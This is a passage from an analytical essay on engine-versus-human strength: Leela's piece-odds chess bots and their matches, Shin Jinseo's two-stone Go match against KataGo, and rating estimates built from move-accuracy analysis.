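The first bot relied on a setting called contempt, which is an assumed Elo difference between the players. Leela's network predicts separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the engine adjusts them to fit that difference (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). If the engine's side is assumed to be much stronger, it rates tense positions above quiet ones, because they give the weaker player more opportunities to go wrong. The bot that played Navara was due to use a contempt of 200 points. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who commentated on that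 match, describes the resulting style in *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024). Already a knight down, the bot would also sacrifice one or two pawns and use the rest to restrict the opponent's pieces.

**Specialised networks.** Contempt worked less well at larger odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks evaluated positions without bishops almost as if the bishops were still there, and so neglected pawn weaknesses. From 2024 the team therefore trained networks specially for odds, starting from a strong existing network and having Leela play a piece down against networks that imitate human players. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network was trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, adds in the same discussion that the two sides never switched colours.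 The network therefore learned to play odds chess for one colour and human-like chess for the other, and could suggest likely human replies during the search.

**Search contempt.** A difficulty remained with the search itself. Leela builds a tree of positions one visit at a time. On each visit it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

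Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through move a so far. P(a) is the probability that the network gives the move before any search. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Moves that turn out well get a growing share of the visits. The same rule chooses the opponent's replies, so they also improve as the search continues. After enough visits, the modelled opponent's replies avoid every trap, so the engine stops setting traps.

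Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, proposed a remedy in *Search-contempt* (2025). The engine searches its own moves as before. At each position where the opponent is to move, it uses the normal rule only up to a fixed number of visits. It then freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks all later replies at random in those proportions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is ten visits and a trap allows three replies. The natural reply has received seven visits, the refutation two, and a third move one. The engine's expected score is 0.80 after the natural reply, 0.05 after the refutation and 0.30 after the third move. With frozen shares, the trap is worth 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.60. An ordinary search would give nearly all later visits to the refutation, and the trap's value would fall towards 0.05, below that of a quiet move worth 0.15 against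 any reply.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the ordinary search, the results got worse somewhere beyond 800 nodes, even though the engine was calculating more. With search contempt, they kept improving because the extra nodes strengthened only the engine's side of the calculation. The bots adopted the method in late February 2025, and Joshi reports that it added about 150 points to their strength against people online.

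The frozen replies resemble human play only as far as the network's early preferences do, which is why the method is combined with the specialised training. A low limit can also cause blunders, because the engine may overlook a strong reply that any good player would find. Mcgowan says the bots now split their nodes between a regular search, which catches most such blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies.

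### Knight odds against grandmasters

The main tests since 2024 differ in time limits as well as in material. The human had only minutes for the whole game, except in Benjamin's match and in Jerusalem.

| Date | Opponent | Odds | Time control | Games | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 10 | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 14 | 4.5–9.5 |
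| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 8 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 9 | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 16 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 14 | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 31 | 9–22 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3+1 | 34 | 20–14 |

Navara, the top Czech player, had a classical rating of 2669. Sadler reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and settled on a few rules, including keeping his king safe, exchanging queens and avoiding complications. He won the first two games, at 5+3, so easily that he shortened the time control to make the match more even. Both of his losses came in the faster games, one of them because he ran out of time.

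Liang's rating, 2687, was almost the same as Navara's, but he faced a specialised network. In the ten games at 3+2 he drew four and lost six. At that speed Navara had won four games, drawn one and lost one. Their scores, 20% and 75%, correspond to a difference of about 430 rating points in the bot's performance. There were too few games for a reliable figure, and Navara's preparation probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, Leela's strength in even games rose by far less than 430 points in those nine months.

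An unofficial match was even more lopsided. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the specialised network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at 15+10. Komodo Dragon had won only 3 of 21 games against grandmasters at that speed.

Benjamin's match tested knight odds at classical speed for the first time. He was 60, with a current rating of 2473 and a peak of 2620. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela searched 20,000 nodes a move, which took about a second. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. In the fourth he had a winning advantage but took a draw by repetition. In the fifth he miscalculated, lost a piece and lost the game, and he then played safely to protect his lead. In *GM Joel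 Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman calls the draw in the last game a miracle, because Leela saved a lost endgame.

Benjamin's 4.5–3.5 win gives the bot a performance rating of about 2430. The score understates his advantage, since he settled for draws in positions where a player behind in the match would have tried to win. After the first three games, the team raised Leela's limit to 30,000 nodes, and the bot won one and drew four of the remaining five. Kaufman concedes that the improvement could be coincidence.

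In blitz, even the world's best players had little chance. The day after Benjamin's match ended, Caruana, then second in the rankings, drew one of his nine games and lost the rest. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that players in the world's top 50 scored 4% in 80 games against the version that Nakamura faced, without a win. Nakamura won his first game, drew two and lost thirteen. He had planned only three games but kept playing in the hope of a second win, and he talked to viewers throughout.

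Kaufman guessed that a 10+5 time control would make knight odds roughly fair for Nakamura. Nakamura's score of 12.5% corresponds to a deficit of 338 Elo points, and a participant in the discussion with Kaufman doubted that a few more minutes could be worth so much. Liang's match offers some support for Kaufman. Outside the 3+2 section, Liang won one game and drew three. The difference between that score and his 3+2 score corresponds to about 330 points, but one different result in those four games would change the figure a lot.

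A node limit controls the bot's search, so its thinking time hardly changes between these events and extra minutes help only the human. The first bot already showed this effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that bot's performance on the FIDE scale at 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In one-minute games with a second added per move, the bot won 178 and drew 2.

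### A rook or a queen

Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven with an extra rook, much worse than he had expected, even though he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen. Nakamura had earlier drawn a match with an extra queen, played at bullet speed, which gives each side about a minute per game.

With one minute on each clock, Leela can give a queen to nearly anyone. By late January 2025, the queen-odds bot had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 at that speed against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Kaufman suggested that Carlsen might be a fair opponent under those conditions. Blass objected that the best classical player isn't necessarily the best at queen-odds bullet, where much of the skill is handling the mouse quickly. According to Kaufman, even the best players needed an extra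 second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to outscore the bot.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight. Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly played at three minutes with no added time. He then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14. The best of the others was Felix Xie, an international master (the title below grandmaster), who scored 25–32.

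The bot's performance rating at 3+1 was about 2614, measured against its opponents' classical FIDE ratings, and over a hundred points higher at the faster speeds. It had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the one-second increment gave players more than a minute of extra time over a game. The rules both helped and hurt the players. They could try repeatedly until they had a good run, and Xiong had a losing score on his first day. But draws, though easy to get, did little to win the prize, so players had a reason to take risks they could have avoided in an ordinary match.

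### Rook odds at classical speed

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 is the best test of large odds in slow games. Players met at a chess club and played on real boards, where they could not get help from an engine. They had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela played at blitz speed from Kaufman's home, on a single graphics card that handled up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5.

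The opponents' average rating was 2166, so a score of 71% gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 2220 to 2460. Twelve of the seventeen players at rook odds were also between 12 and 23 years old, and the ratings of improving juniors tend to lag behind their strength. If the players were underrated by 100 points on average, Leela's performance rating should be 100 points higher.

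Draws also complicate the calculation. The bot's settings treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so the bot often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on, which may be why Leela's performance rating was higher, at 2417, in the 17 games against titled players. A draw is also easier to get for a player who only wants a draw. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who likes to lock the pawns and shuffle his pieces, reported nine draws and one loss in ten blitz games at queen-for-knight odds.

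Based on the Jerusalem results and earlier experience, Kaufman estimates that at this speed the engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 when it gives rook odds and about 2600 when it gives knight odds. He adds about 100 points to both figures if the starting time is halved to 45 minutes, and the same amount for Fischer Random chess.

The estimate for rook odds is in the upper part of the range that the 31 games allow. There is less evidence about knight odds. Leela won both knight-odds games in Jerusalem, against opponents rated 2463 and 2081, but two games are almost no evidence of how it would do against a 2600-rated grandmaster. Benjamin's match suggests a rating of about 2430 for the January 2025 version. Adding the 150 points that Joshi claims for search contempt would bring that close to 2600, but the claimed gain is based on online games, most of them fast, and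 may be smaller against a grandmaster with an hour on the clock.

Kaufman also used the event to estimate how much slow play helps people. In blitz, mostly at 3+2, the rook-odds bot had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. The Jerusalem figure is 588 points lower, so he concludes that the slower speed improves human play at rook odds by about 600 points. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500. But the two groups of players were very different, and the bot's search had changed between February and November. If only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the difference is 492 points, so slow play no longer appears to help more at odds than in ordinary chess.

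The same experience led him to revise the piece values. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, he puts knight odds at about 3, bishop odds at 3.5, rook odds at 4 and queen odds at 8. He regards the traditional 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen as endgame values. At the start of a game the rook stands in a corner behind pawns, and Leela can often create trouble before the opponent's extra rook comes into play.

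Kaufman, the main chronicler of this project, also works on it. He writes the bots' opening book, tunes their settings, tests new versions and runs them on his own computers. Most of the games are public on Lichess, so anyone can check the scores, and he reports the losses. His break-even ratings are harder to check because they depend on judgements about underrated juniors and about time controls at which the bot has played few strong opponents. No independent group has repeated the Jerusalem test.

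### What an odds result measures

A side that starts a knight or a rook down almost certainly loses against perfect play, so a human who only draws at those odds has missed a win. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook and plenty of time won only 5 of 31 games. Odds matches, like even games, do not show how close the engine comes to perfect play.

Perfect play offers no guidance in a lost position, so Leela has to find the positions where a person is most likely to go wrong, and play well enough to take advantage when that happens. The score depends on both Leela and its opponents, so a higher score could mean either that Leela sets better traps or that its opponents fall for more of them.

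M Ansari, a regular opponent of the bots, argued after Nakamura's rook-odds match that their tricky moves work because people eventually fall for a tactic, and that they would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, replying that avoiding even exchanges makes sense against any opponent for the side that is behind, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He added that Leela does about as well against human-like programs as against people of equal strength in standard chess, so nerves and fatigue probably don't explain all of the bots' success. But those programs learned from human games and probably share many human blind spots, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that success depends on specifically human errors. Kaufman himself expects the bots to have a smaller advantage against traditional engines.

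An engine's strength at odds can also change without a matching change in its ordinary strength. Joshi's figures show this most clearly. With the ordinary search, going from 800 to 20,000 nodes made the bot worse at queen odds, although an increase that large makes Leela much stronger in even games. A rating estimated from queen-odds results alone would therefore have fallen.

Odds are also hard to convert into Elo because a knight has no fixed value in rating points. Leela Chess Zero's rule of thumb from 2024 equated one pawn of material with about 70 points of performance. By that rule, the difference between knight and rook odds, then put at 1.6 pawns, would be about 110 points. In Kaufman's break-even ratings for classical play, the difference is 200 points, even though he now values it at only one pawn of material. Players more often fail to use an extra piece in faster games, so its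 value in rating points probably depends on speed as well as on the strength of the players.

The rule fails when used to estimate an engine's rating in ordinary chess from its results at knight odds. At 70 points a pawn, a knight would be worth 210 points, so an engine that broke even with a 2600-rated grandmaster at knight odds would be rated 2810 in ordinary chess, about level with Carlsen. Yet even the lowest of the conversions from the engine lists put a leading engine at about 3200. The first knight must therefore be worth several times as much as the rule implies, but calculating its value requires already knowing the rating gap that the odds match was supposed to measure.

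## How many stones can a Go engine give the best professional?

Go handicaps measure a gap in strength more finely than chess odds, because both the handicap and the result can be counted in points. If a player starts 18 points ahead and wins by 5, the opponent has made up 13 points. If a grandmaster wins a chess game with an extra knight, the result shows that a knight was enough, but not whether a smaller advantage would have been.

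### From stones to points

At the rule of thumb of 14 points a stone, the usual two-stone handicap is worth about 21 points, but direct estimates are a little lower. When Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones against KataGo in July 2026, the engine evaluation on the Korean broadcast initially had him 18.5 points ahead, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) put the handicap at about 17 points. A learner commenting on Go Magic's course about the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), got 19 from an engine at home.

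Each further stone adds about 14 points, which gives a rough scale.

| Handicap, with half a point of komi | Approximate head start in points |
|---|---|
| Black moves first, no extra stones | 7 |
| Two stones | 18 to 21 |
| Three stones | 32 to 35 |
| Four stones | 46 to 49 |
| Six stones | 74 to 77 |

Players can also set a handicap in points alone. Morse told Lantz that he practises against KataGo from an empty board with 35 points of komi in his favour, worth about three stones. With komi, organisers could adjust a handicap one point at a time, whereas in chess the only steps between a knight and a rook are combinations of pawns. Komi and stones of equal point value may not be equally easy to defend, though, because komi is safe from the start, while a player has to turn handicap stones into territory.

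The broadcast also gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. Engines calculate winning chances as if both sides will play about as well as they do, so this figure reflects the value of two stones between equally matched engines. By Elo's formula, a 99% score corresponds to a gap of about 800 rating points. Near the top of the scale, a few points of territory can therefore offset a very large rating gap, and an engine could be many hundreds of Elo points above the best human and still have difficulty winning when it gives two stones.

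### Professionals at two, three and four stones

Most of the earlier evidence comes from informal games. Any professional can challenge FineArt, an engine developed by the Chinese company Tencent, on the Fox Go server at two stones, with a minute for each move. Morse puts FineArt's winning rate at about 90%, slightly lower against the best players and usually higher against an average professional. He adds that professionals who win usually do so by half a point, or by 1.5 or 3.5 at most.

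A professional who starts with 18.5 points and wins by half a point has lost 18 of them to the engine. Most of FineArt's opponents lost more. But Morse was giving a general impression and cited no published record. The players also had little at stake and only a minute a move, which is short for positions this complicated.

Reports about KataGo are similar. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that it dominates professionals at two stones and wins a fair number of games at three and four. In *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, an official of the Korea Baduk Association, the sport's governing body in South Korea, told 박 (Park) that professionals other than Shin could not hold out at three stones and sometimes lost at four.

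Shin's practice record was better. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* reports that before he was offered a match, he had never beaten KataGo at two stones and had never lost at three. That puts his break-even handicap at the time between about 18 and 35 points. Once he started preparing seriously, he began to win at two stones too, though he didn't say how often.

Even so, few people in Korean Go expected him to win the match. Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) reports that most insiders would have counted a single win as a success. According to The Korea Times, some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. Six stones would be worth around 75 points, and it seems unlikely that Shin needed so many if he never lost at three.

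### The conditions in July 2026

Shin played KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July, ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. He took a two-stone handicap in every game, and all three games were to be played whatever the score. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports his view that humans could not beat an engine on even terms but that three stones would favour him. He received 50 million won (about $34,000) for each game and another 50 million for each win, and two wins would also earn him a car.

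Shin had five hours for each game, after which he would have had 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News*, could not calculate during Shin's turns. The online Go platform Tygem ran it on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model that was several years old. *Korea JoongAng Daily* writes that it reportedly searched 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Shin practised at home on a newer card, the RTX 5090. He had not played against the machine used in the match beforehand, but he expected it to be about as strong as his own.

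The time limits gave Shin much more thinking time than KataGo. Game 2 lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. KataGo made 145 moves with at most 20 seconds for each, so it used no more than about 48 minutes, while Shin used about four hours.

He planned to avoid fights. He estimated his winning chances at under 10% if a game turned into a middle-game battle and at 60 to 70% or more if it reached the endgame quietly.

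### The three games

In game 1, KataGo's second move approached a corner stone from three spaces away, high on the board. Segye Ilbo reports that Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said while commentating on television that he had never seen the move before. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it also made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin explained that he took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him, so he played too defensively.

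Shin kept his lead into the middle game. According to Segye Ilbo, the lead shrank sharply after he made a mistake at move 90, and he then tried too hard to recover. At move 102 he tried to surround a large group of white stones in the centre. The group escaped, and KataGo went ahead for the first time. Shin resigned after 245 moves with almost two hours left on his clock, when the engine evaluation had him 28.8 points behind.

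Early in game 2, KataGo invaded Shin's lower-right corner, and Shin chose one of the longest and most complicated joseki known. The sequence took 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board, leaving less room for KataGo to catch up. Shin knew the moves by heart. KataGo's search has no information about what its opponent has memorised, so Morse thinks it greatly overestimated how hard the sequence would be for Shin.

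In the middle game, he broke his own rule about fighting by cutting White's central group in two when a quieter move was available. KataGo's counterattack lowered his estimated winning chance to 89%, and he admitted afterwards that he had briefly thought he was losing. He had checked the clock before the cut and said he would not have risked it if he had been short of time. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

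Game 3 went much closer to his plan. KataGo started in a different part of the corner, and Shin spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first reply. He explains in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* that he knew a reply that had worked in practice but wanted to try a new direction. By about move 80 he had built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre. The commentator Park Jung-sang, also a professional, told Segye Ilbo (*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*) that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple.

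Shin won game 3 by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Morse knew of no professional who had beaten FineArt by so much at two stones.

### How many points Shin gave back

White moves first in a handicap game, so Shin played 122 of the 245 moves in game 1, 145 of the 290 in game 2 and 110 of the 221 in game 3. The following figures assume that he started each game 18.5 points ahead.

| Game | Final margin for Shin | Points given back | Points per move by Shin |
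|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.8 at resignation | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | +11.5 | 7 | 0.06 |

In both of his wins, Shin gave back less than a tenth of a point per move. These figures are net of any points KataGo lost, so if KataGo lost 3 points in game 3, Shin lost 10.

Morse calls it absurd to think that Shin could match KataGo without handicap stones, even with the first move and almost no komi. He points out that 7 points is about the value of moving first, so Shin would have finished about level on those terms if he had played just as well as he did with the stones. But Shin's way of playing depended on his lead, because he could give up a point or two whenever a safer move was available. In an even game, every such concession would put him behind. Shin said he would have to return to his usual fighting style in an even game, and he rated his chances in a fight with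 KataGo at under 10%.

The margins of Shin's wins are also hard to interpret. Shin said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when behind, even if the safe moves lead to a certain loss. A human professional trailing by ten points near the end would start complications that usually make the loss larger but sometimes win the game. KataGo's cautious play probably kept the margins of games 2 and 3 smaller than they would have been against such a player, and may also have made Shin's wins safer.

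Game 1 has the opposite problem, because some of the 47 points came from Shin's attempts to recover. Once he was behind, he had little reason to keep the margin small and good reason to gamble.

### What three games can establish

Two wins in three games are compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99% (exact 95% confidence interval). If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, as professionals' results against FineArt suggest, he would have won at least two of the three only 2.8% of the time. With a 30% chance he would have done so 22% of the time, and with a 50% chance, half the time.

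The match is therefore fairly good evidence that Shin, well prepared and with five hours, does better than professionals do in fast games against FineArt. It cannot show whether he or KataGo is the favourite at two stones, because reliably distinguishing a player who wins 65% of such games from one who wins 50% would take about 85 games. According to Morse, the organisers hope to hold a match every year. At three games per match, playing 85 games would take nearly thirty years.

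The margins contain more information than the results, and they suggest that Shin would need a slightly larger handicap to break even, although he won the match. He gave back an average of about 23 points a game, which is more than two stones are worth. The disagreement between the margins and the results comes entirely from his collapse in game 1. The margins also vary so much that the standard error of the average is about 12 points, and a range of one standard error either side covers handicaps from less than two stones to three.

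Shin told The Korea Times that he still could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo at two stones. Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that he also said he would like to try from a less favourable position next time. His practice results and the match together suggest a break-even handicap of about two stones under these conditions, perhaps a few points more or less. It is no longer plausible that he would need six stones.

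Shin's result also seems inconsistent with the reports about other professionals. If he breaks even at two stones and they lose at three, he should be at least one stone, or 14 points, stronger than they are. Shin is the strongest player in the world by a clear margin, but if he were 14 points stronger than other top professionals, they would almost never beat him in even games. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from the conditions. He prepared specifically for KataGo, had far more time than players get online and was playing for a large prize. The chess odds matches suggest that time alone can matter a great deal.

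### Was KataGo held back?

KataGo may have been weaker because it was not allowed to ponder, which means calculating during Shin's turns. Pondering would have given it about six times as much calculating time in game 2, although it would have spent some of that time on replies that Shin did not play. How much stronger this would have made KataGo depends on how much its play improves with more search.

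The second setting is KataGo's handicap mode. Morse says some of its features were turned down for this match, which he thinks probably explains the size of Shin's win in game 3. He also believes KataGo could have won the fight in game 2 with the full handicap mode. People who ran KataGo at home with much more search found different moves in that fight.

Morse is the only source for the claim about the handicap settings, and one of his observations fits it badly. KataGo's strange approach move at the start of game 1 looked to him like a product of the handicap mode. He says the move would be extremely unlikely without that mode, though still possible because KataGo's search has a small random element. Either the settings were not what he understood them to be, or KataGo happened to play a very rare move.

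He expects the organisers to keep the two stones for a rematch but turn on both pondering and the handicap mode. If Shin wins again, they might reduce his handicap to the first move without komi and turn both settings off again. A rematch with both settings on would help show how much their absence affected the first result, though a different score over three games could easily be due to chance.

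### Why stones can understate an engine's lead

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself in games that started roughly even. When it gives a two-stone handicap, it would already lose about 99% of the time against an equally strong opponent. Its search assumes strong replies, so it has the same difficulty as an ordinary chess engine that starts a knight down.

KataGo has an advantage over such a chess engine because it estimates the margin in points as well as the winning chance. Even in a lost position, it can choose a move that loses by 10 points over one that loses by 15. But the move that loses the fewest points against perfect replies may be easy to answer. A professional giving stones to an amateur often plays a slightly overambitious move instead, hoping the amateur will not find the refutation.

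The handicap mode is meant to encourage such moves. In some of KataGo's training games, one side had up to eight times as many playouts as the other, and the network knew which side had more. It learned to prefer positions where a shallow search goes wrong when it had more playouts, and to simplify when it had fewer. Because the same network played both sides, the weaker side soon learned to avoid any trick that worked too well. The training therefore favoured general ways of exploiting a weaker opponent over particular traps.

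But the weaker opponent in those games was still KataGo, with less search. A human professional makes different mistakes, and this training does not prepare the engine for things like Shin's memorised joseki in game 2. The Leela odds bots trained against imitations of human players and improved far more at odds than in even games. Millions of human Go games are available for similar training, so an engine trained this way could probably give professionals more stones than KataGo can, even if it evaluated positions no better.

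This problem should get worse as the handicap increases. White starts a two-stone game about 18 points behind, and KataGo's training included some games that began with handicap stones. At six stones or more, White trails by about 75 points and can win only if Black makes a series of large mistakes, which KataGo has no particular skill in provoking. A strong human teacher, who knows what weaker players find difficult, may well be better than KataGo at giving an amateur six stones, even though the teacher would lose to KataGo in an even game.

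Game 1 suggests what an engine with that skill might do to a professional. Shin estimated that the unusual approach move lost KataGo about a point, and he lost more than 47 points in the rest of the game. Whether the move came from the handicap mode or from chance, it took him out of the positions he had prepared for.

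## How good are the best players' moves when checked one by one?

Shin's match with KataGo produced three results and Benjamin's match with Leela eight, too few to measure a gap in strength precisely. Checking individual moves gives a much larger sample. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, estimates that a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important decisions. Anyone can also check the moves of players who never faced an engine, including champions who died before computers existed. The hard part is deciding which moves were mistakes and how much each one worsened the player's position.

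### Scoring a single move

To check a move, an engine evaluates the position twice, once assuming its own preferred move and once after the move played. Suppose White could have kept an advantage of 0.30 pawns but played a move that left the evaluation at −0.50, meaning that Black is half a pawn ahead. White has given up 0.80 pawns, so the move has a centipawn loss of 80. A player's average centipawn loss is the mean over all their moves in the game.

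This average treats every hundredth of a pawn alike. A fall from +9 to +7 costs 200 centipawns, and so does a fall from +2 to 0. At +7 the player is still winning easily, while at 0 a probable win has gone. Lichess, the free chess site, therefore converts evaluations to winning chances with a formula based on real games:

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position is 50%, so the figure behaves like an expected score. In the example, White's chance falls from 52.8% to 45.4%, a loss of about 7 percentage points. A drop from +2 to 0 lowers the chance by almost 18 points, but a drop from +9 to +7 lowers it by less than 4.

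The conversion from evaluation to expected score depends on who is playing. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in play between engines. If nearly all the other games are draws, the expected score is about 75%. The Lichess formula gives 59% for the same evaluation, because people often fail to win with an advantage that would be enough for an engine.

Many sites turn the loss of winning chances into an accuracy percentage. According to Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, this has become the most popular measure, although there is no single formula for it. Accuracy can also hide large differences between games. Cmiel (2025), in *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match*, gives an example from the 2024 title match between Ding Liren of China and Gukesh Dommaraju of India. Games 2 and 7 were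 both drawn, with about 96% accuracy. The players made almost no mistakes in game 2. In game 7 they made errors worth a whole point, but the game was so long that these barely affected the average.

That comparison comes from Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) measures each mistake in game points, as the expected score the move gives up according to the engine. Turning a draw into a loss counts as 0.5, and turning a win into a loss counts as 1. Ismail adds up these points over the game without dividing by the number of moves, so a long quiet phase doesn't make a blunder count for less.

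### Estimating a rating from the moves

In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared the world champions by the average difference in evaluation between the engine's top move and the move played, with some adjustment for the complexity of the positions. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth criticise them for using the program Crafty to search only 12 half-moves ahead, and for evaluating only two moves in each position. Missing the engine's top move matters a lot when that move is far better than the rest, but not when five moves are about equally good, because a strong player might choose any of them.

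Regan and Haworth had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in each position, searching 13 half-moves ahead. They used more than 6,000 tournament games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2600 or 2700. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

They also found that players' raw errors grow as a position becomes more lopsided. To allow for this, they shrink each loss according to how far ahead or behind the player is. With both evaluations in pawns and on the same side of zero, the scaled loss is

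δ = |ln(1 + |best|) − ln(1 + |played|)|

Falling from +2 to 0 gives a scaled loss of 1.10, and falling from +9 to +7 gives 0.22. Their model then treats the player as someone who picks moves at random, with better moves more likely. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with scaled loss δ has probability

p = p₀^(e^((δ/s)^c))

and the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. The number s measures sensitivity, and a player with a low s notices small differences. The number c measures how consistently the player avoids poor moves. Both come from fitting the model to real games.

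In a hypothetical even position with only two legal moves, one that keeps the balance and one that loses a pawn, the model gives a 10% chance of choosing the worse move when fitted to players rated 2700 and 21% when fitted to players rated 1600. Real positions offer many more choices, but the difference between strong and weak players is also modest in the actual data from 2006 to 2009.

| Rating of both players | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average scaled error in pawns |
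|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

By Elo's formula, a player rated 2700 would score more than 99% against one rated 1600. Yet players at these two ratings differ by only 13 percentage points in how often they play the engine's first choice, and the weaker players' average error is only about two and a half times as large. A player who is only slightly better per move can therefore win almost every game.

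For groups with the same rating, the errors were also about the same in the late 1970s as thirty years later. Regan used this steady relation to estimate ratings from moves alone:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A difference of 0.01 pawns in average error corresponds to about 154 rating points. Some players face easier positions than others, so Regan fits s and c to a player's own games and then calculates the average error those values would produce on a fixed set of positions from the championship events of 2005 to 2007.

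The method works well for large samples. From nearly 52,000 moves played in the strongest tournaments up to early 2012, Regan estimates a rating of 2742, close to the players' actual average of 2760. Estimates from single matches are much less reliable. For Bobby Fischer in his 1972 title match, the estimate is 2650, with a 95% range from 2434 to 2867, while his actual rating was 2785.

The type of game still affects the estimate, even with a fixed set of positions. In the match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov that began in 1984, their combined estimate was 2588 for games 1 to 9, 3002 for games 10 to 29 and 2771 for the rest. The 95% ranges for the first two stretches do not overlap. The middle stretch included a run of 17 draws and averaged 41 analysed moves a game, against 65 in the first nine. The two players probably didn't improve by 400 points within a few weeks, so short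 draws seem to make players look stronger than they are.

The line reaches zero error at 3571, and Regan infers that perfect play, as measured by Rybka, has a rating under 3600. That is a long extrapolation, because he fitted the line only to players rated between 2200 and 2700. Zero error also means only agreement with Rybka, which at this depth was about as strong as a player rated 2650 to 2700, so it is a long way from perfect play.

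### Accuracy in title matches

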